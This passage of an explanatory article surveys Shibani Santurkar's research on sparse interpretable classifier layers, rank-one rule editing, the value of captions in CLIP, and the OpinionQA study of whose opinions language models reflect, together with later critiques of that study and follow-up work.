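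λ · [ (1 − α)/2 · ‖β‖₂² + α · ‖β‖₁ ]

The second term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of them to exactly zero. The first term keeps the remaining weights small and stable, and λ sets the overall strength of both terms. With 20 to 30 features per class, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

In a user study, people saw pictures of five features that the classifier used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They then guessed which of three photographs the classifier would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% of the time with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

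The sparse layer also made errors easier to trace. For over 30% of the model's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. The group showed people these images beside a picture of the feature responsible, without naming any class. People agreed that the image contained the feature's pattern about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. In one case the pattern was "red tips". To fix this, the group suggested adding training pictures of maracas without red tips.

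A sparse layer is a new classifier, so its flaws might not exist in the original model. The group tested this on a language model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without bias against religious or ethnic groups. The sparse version used words for such groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments it had correctly marked as toxic changed its answer 74.4% of the time. The original model marked the same edited comments as harmless 62.2% of the time, so it had the flaw too.

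### Rewriting a rule from one example

The usual way to fix a bad rule is to collect more data and retrain the classifier. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) describes how to change the rule directly in the weights, with almost no new data. Santurkar and her co-authors adapted a method that David Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators.

In one of their examples, an ImageNet classifier labelled a motor scooter on snow "snowmobile" and a traffic light in a snowy scene "snowplow". The group wanted the classifier to respond to snow on the ground the way it did to road.

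The method treats a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. At each position in the image, the layer takes in a list of numbers, the key k, and puts out another list, the value v. In the simplest case v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The edit has three steps:

1. Take a photograph of a vehicle on a road, and make a copy in which snow covers the road.
2. Run both through the network. Record the layer's key k\* where the copy has snow, and its value v\* at the same place in the original.
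3. Change W to a new matrix W′ that maps k\* to v\*, so that later layers receive the signal for road when the image shows snow.

Many matrices would do this, and the best choice is one that barely changes the layer's output for anything else. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over the keys from a large set of ordinary images. The matrix that satisfies W′k\* = v\* with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for those keys is

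W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The added part is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change to W. For any other key k, it shifts the output by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the snow key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it after C⁻¹ is applied. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary images, so a feature that snow shares with many other things has little influence.

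Real layers are not purely linear, and snow covers many positions with slightly different keys. The group therefore used d, the main direction of the snow keys, in place of k\*, and searched for the column Λ that minimizes

Σ ‖ v\*ᵢⱼ − f(k\*ᵢⱼ ; W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ) ‖

Here f is the whole layer, and the sum runs over the snowy positions (i, j). A 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 weights, but Λ has only 512 numbers to fit, which limits how much the edit can overfit to one picture.

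The edit does not use the vehicle's label, so it can help with classes that were not in the example. After the edit, the classifier correctly recognized the motor scooter and the traffic light.

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the network, training it a little more on the snowy copy with the correct label. Nothing in this training identifies the snow as the problem, so the network can reduce its loss simply by favoring that label. In the group's comparisons, both methods corrected errors on the class in the example. The edit also reduced errors on other classes, while fine-tuning often introduced new ones there.

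The formula also shows where side effects are likely. The edit acts wherever the snow key appears, including in images of real snowplows and snowmobiles, for which snow is a useful clue. Overall accuracy could hide such errors, since a large loss on a few of 1,000 classes barely changes the average. Testing the edit separately on the classes for which the old rule was right would be a better check. Several edits to one layer could also interfere with each other, because C limits their effect on ordinary keys only on average.

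The group also edited CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with captions. CLIP may label an object "iPod" if a piece of paper with that word is stuck to it. To counter this, the group mapped the keys for the lettering to the values for blank paper.

### When captions help a model learn

CLIP's features worked unusually well on new tasks, and many researchers credited the captions it was trained on. But CLIP also differed from earlier models in its data and in many details of its training. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, a similar method that uses only images. SimCLR learns to match two altered versions of the same picture among many others, while CLIP learns to match a picture with its caption.

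The group trained both models from scratch with the same image network and the same pictures, altered in the same ways. They froze the features, trained a linear classifier on top for each of 12 other datasets, and averaged the accuracy. COCO's captions come from paid writers who described what each picture shows. Conceptual Captions uses filtered text from web pages, and YFCC uses the titles that people gave their Flickr photographs.

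| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP, one original caption | CLIP, five captions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 58.8% |

For the last column, CLIP was trained on one of the five captions, chosen at random each time. People wrote the extra captions for COCO, and BLIP, a captioning model, generated all five for the other two datasets.

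When there were few images, training with poor captions worked worse than training with no captions. Flickr titles often add a joke or some background instead of describing the photograph, and one COCO caption helped about as much as five of them. Varied wording also hurt. When the group wrote artificial captions from COCO's object labels, CLIP did best when the captions mentioned every object and always used the same name for each. Giving each image several captions reduced the harm from varied wording, even when the captions were only a language model's paraphrases of a single original.

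More data also helped CLIP, which overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC, while SimCLR gained little from further images. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images, which goes somewhat beyond an experiment that stopped at 2 million images and tested only object recognition. BLIP had also learned from captioned images, so its captions added knowledge from outside the three datasets. The results better support the conclusion that captions help when they describe what is in the picture, and that a large dataset can partly make up for captions that don't.

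## Whose opinions do language models reflect, and can surveys tell?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and five colleagues at Stanford compared language models' answers with those of people in opinion polls. They used polls because a question about gun control has no correct answer, so a model's response can't be checked against a label as an image classifier's can, even if some labels are bad. They use "opinions" as shorthand for answers that reflect the people who wrote the training text, gave feedback on the models or designed them, and do not think models have opinions of their own.

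### From a poll question to a score

Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the US between 2017 and 2021. The topics range from guns and abortion to driverless cars and family life. Because Pew also recorded details such as respondents' age, income, religion and party, the researchers could work out each question's opinion distribution (the share of people choosing each answer) for the whole public and for 60 demographic groups.

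A program shows the model the question and the possible answers, labelled A, B, C and so on, followed by the word "Answer:". It then reads the probability the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the model's opinion distribution. The program leaves out the option "Refused", which the group compared separately.

To score the match, the group numbered the answers in order from 1 to N and used the Wasserstein distance (WD). This is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps it moves. For one question,

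alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Representativeness is the average score over all questions when the model gets no special prompting.

Suppose a question has four answers ("a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all"). A model gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and the shares of people who choose them (invented here) are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching the people's answers means moving 0.15 from the first answer to the second, 0.30 from the second to the third, and 0.10 from the third to the fourth. These amounts add up to a WD of 0.55, so alignment is 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

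The score depends on the order of the answers. If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. But Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order. Santurkar's group placed a final answer such as "neither good nor bad" at the average of the others. When the answers are unordered categories, the distance depends partly on an arbitrary numbering.

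### What the 2023 tests found

The group tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all older than GPT-4. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. The others also had human-feedback tuning, which is further training on answers that people have written or rated.

Each of the 60 demographic groups matched the US public better than any model did. Most models were about as close to the public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change. OpenAI's tuned models were further from the public than its base models, although the tuning was meant to bring them closer to what people want.

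Tuning also changed which groups the models matched best. OpenAI's base model davinci was closer to people with incomes under $30,000 (0.801) than to those with $100,000 or more (0.777). Text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study, was closer to the higher-income group (0.708, compared with 0.692 for the lower-income group). The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models also moved closer to those of liberals and people with more education. AI21's tuned model still behaved much like the base models, so not all tuning has this effect.

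The shift fit what OpenAI had published about the workers who gave feedback for an earlier model. They were mostly young, many had degrees, and almost none were 65 or older. In her OpenAI talk, Santurkar also noted that many of the workers were Southeast Asian, and linked this to the tuned models' closeness to followers of some Asian religions. That link is weaker, because text-davinci-003 matched Hindus better than Protestants, but Hindus were the religious group that text-davinci-002 matched worst. According to the paper, OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models or details about the workers, so the fit doesn't prove that the workers' feedback caused the shift.

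The model text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, while real Democrats disagree with each other. When Santurkar and her colleagues replaced each political group's distribution with its most common answer, the model matched liberals and moderates much better. It would have scored as highly representative of Democrats on a test that used only the most common answer.

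The models weren't consistent across topics either. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. The demographic group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model.

The researchers then measured steerability, or how well a model's answers match a group's opinions when it is told to answer as a member. They used 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. Each prompt identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography or a direct instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models improved modestly, but the gaps between groups remained. The score used whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question, which favored the models. In the talk, Santurkar called this a very simplistic form of steering and suggested studying models that pick up a user's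 views from conversation.

Later work has found similar limits. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) summarizes several studies in which personas or example answers narrowed the gaps without closing them. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) examined which opinions go together, which OpinionQA's score does not measure. They steered a small model towards ten groups and compared its answers with people's answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Training on text by each group's members matched the answers to single questions better than prompting did, but prompting was slightly better at reproducing the links between questions. Neither method came close to the human pattern.

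### How Santurkar's group wanted the scores used

Santurkar and her co-authors describe OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched people perfectly would also copy their prejudices, and no model can match two groups that disagree. Better steering could help personalize a model, but it could also worsen polarization and create echo chambers.

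In September 2023, Santurkar and the same co-authors wrote a policy brief for Stanford's Institute on Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They advised policymakers to encourage research on how to evaluate language models, including their bias, fairness and toxicity. Such evaluations could eventually let regulators compare a model's behavior with people's preferences, but the co-authors said much more progress is needed before models can support work such as policy analysis. They also said the study did not address whether, or when, models should match human opinions.

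### Are the models just spreading their answers evenly?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argued that these scores may carry little information about the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and read the letter probabilities the same way. They also repeated each question with the answers reordered, so that each answer appeared under different letters.

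A model that responds only to the content should choose each letter equally often across all the orders. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter "A", and small models often chose it almost regardless of the question. One likely reason is that "A" is a common first word in English sentences. When the researchers relabelled "B" as "I", another common first word, small models favored "I" instead.

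Averaging over the different orders cancels this bias. The base models then gave every answer nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still more evenly spread than the census answers. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly can get a high alignment score. In the worked example, a model that gave each of the four answers 25% would have a WD of 0.50 and an alignment of 0.83, slightly higher than the model whose answers seemed to reflect a view. If another group's shares were 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the same even split would score only 0.63. The model would then appear to represent the first group better, even though its answers did not depend on the question.

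The researchers found this pattern in the Pew surveys as well. People on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in the categories of income, ideology and religion. Santurkar's team had found that base models matched these same groups best. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the 2023 paper singled out as poorly represented, had the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

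Santurkar's group had checked for order effects by repeating their study with the answers in a random order. These are the alignment scores for five political groups:

| Political group | davinci, original order | davinci, random order | text-davinci-003, original order | text-davinci-003, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
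| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.711 | 0.703 |

The check used only one random order per question, so a bias towards "A" could still affect every answer. But "A" would stand for a liberal answer on some questions and a conservative one on others, so over 1,498 questions most of the effect should cancel out. Text-davinci-003's lean towards liberals grew, with its gap between liberals and very conservative people rising from 0.060 to 0.069.

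An even spread can't easily explain that lean either, because moderates' answers are the most evenly spread, yet text-davinci-003 matched liberals better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the shift after tuning could also come from answer bias, but they left OpenAI's models out of their Pew tests because of the cost. Their objection therefore seriously weakens the claims about which groups base models represent and about older and widowed people, but does much less to weaken the finding that text-davinci-003 leaned liberal.

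Santurkar's group also pointed out that people are sensitive to the order of answers. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which nine models generally did not show the same survey biases as people. The paper itself found extreme biases towards "yes" or "no" in current models, including reasoning models. *GYROval* (2026) treats the size of such answer biases as well established, though researchers still disagree about their direction.

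The effect on a political score can be large. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that ignored the questions and always picked the first option on the Political Compass test, "Strongly Disagree", would score +4.36 on the social scale, which is substantially authoritarian.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter of a model's reply with the answer in its text, which is what chatbot users read. It tested six tuned models on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. The most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Some replies began with a word such as "Sure" instead of a letter, and others declined to answer.

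The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the time. Santurkar's group had reported refusal rates as low as 1–2% for tuned models, but they tested different models and measured only the probability of the letter assigned to "Refused". Written answers were also more stable in five of the six models when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options.

One of the prompts that Santurkar's group used to check their results included a sample question with the answer "C". Wang and colleagues found that with this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction to start with a single letter. A sample answer can push the model towards one option on an opinion question, which has no correct answer.

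Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the question format can change which model's answers look most like people's. They asked three small tuned models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender as multiple choice, as agreement scales and as open questions. Mistral 7B was closest to the human answers on the multiple-choice and open questions but furthest away on the scales, and Gemma 12B showed the reverse. Part of the difference came from how the researchers turned the scale ratings into distributions rather than from the models' behavior.

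### Base and tuned models without answer letters

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided letters altogether in one of their tests. They used 59 questions about the economy from one of the surveys in OpinionQA and three pairs of recent models, each with a base and a tuned version. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. In a second test, the models saw the options and predicted what share of people would choose each one. The researchers ran both tests for the general public and for six demographic groups. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so lower is better:

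| Model pair | Base, own answers | Tuned, own answers | Base, predictions | Tuned, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

An even split would score 0.582. In every pair, the base model's own answers were closer to people's than the tuned model's were, and two of the three tuned models did worse than an even split. The tuned models were generally better when asked to predict the shares, though the 7B pair was almost level, and its base version was slightly ahead on a measure that ignores the order of the answers.

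When answering as members of a group, the base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and the tuned models roughly doubled them. This supports the 2023 claims that base models are closer to the public than tuned ones and that tuning can turn a group's views into a caricature. The study did not test whether tuning moves models towards the views of liberal, educated or wealthy people.

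It also partly answers the objection that base models only spread their answers evenly. Measured by Wasserstein distance, their written answers were closer to the poll results than an even split was in 20 of 21 comparisons, but in only 11 of 21 when the measure ignored the order of the answer options. The evidence covers only one topic, and the poll dates from 2019, several years before the models' training data ends.

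### How tuning can exaggerate a majority

None of these comparisons can show why tuning shifts a model's opinions, because companies rarely publish whose views their tuning data contains. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled whose views the data contained. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different most common answers, and wrote 25 rewordings of each question. They then made 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

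They tuned three base models in five ways. All five began by training the model to copy the answers, and four added training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reinforcement learning, or both. On questions that the training data covered, all five amplified the imbalance in the training answers. If 70% of those answers were Democratic, for example, the tuned model gave the Democratic answer on more than 70% of the questions where it gave either party's answer. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

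Amplification was weakest when tuning ended with reinforcement learning, and letting the models reason before answering also reduced it. Training the models further to copy answers from a balanced set could remove an existing lean. Training on preferred and rejected answers removed less of it. Removing a strong lean required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

These results make the 2023 explanation more plausible, since a modest majority among the people who give feedback could become a larger one in the model. They don't show that this happened at OpenAI, because Liu and colleagues trained only on survey answers, which teaches opinions much more directly than rating a chatbot's replies to ordinary requests. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) sets up a test closer to that situation, with simulated feedback based on how Democrats and Republicans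 answered OpinionQA.
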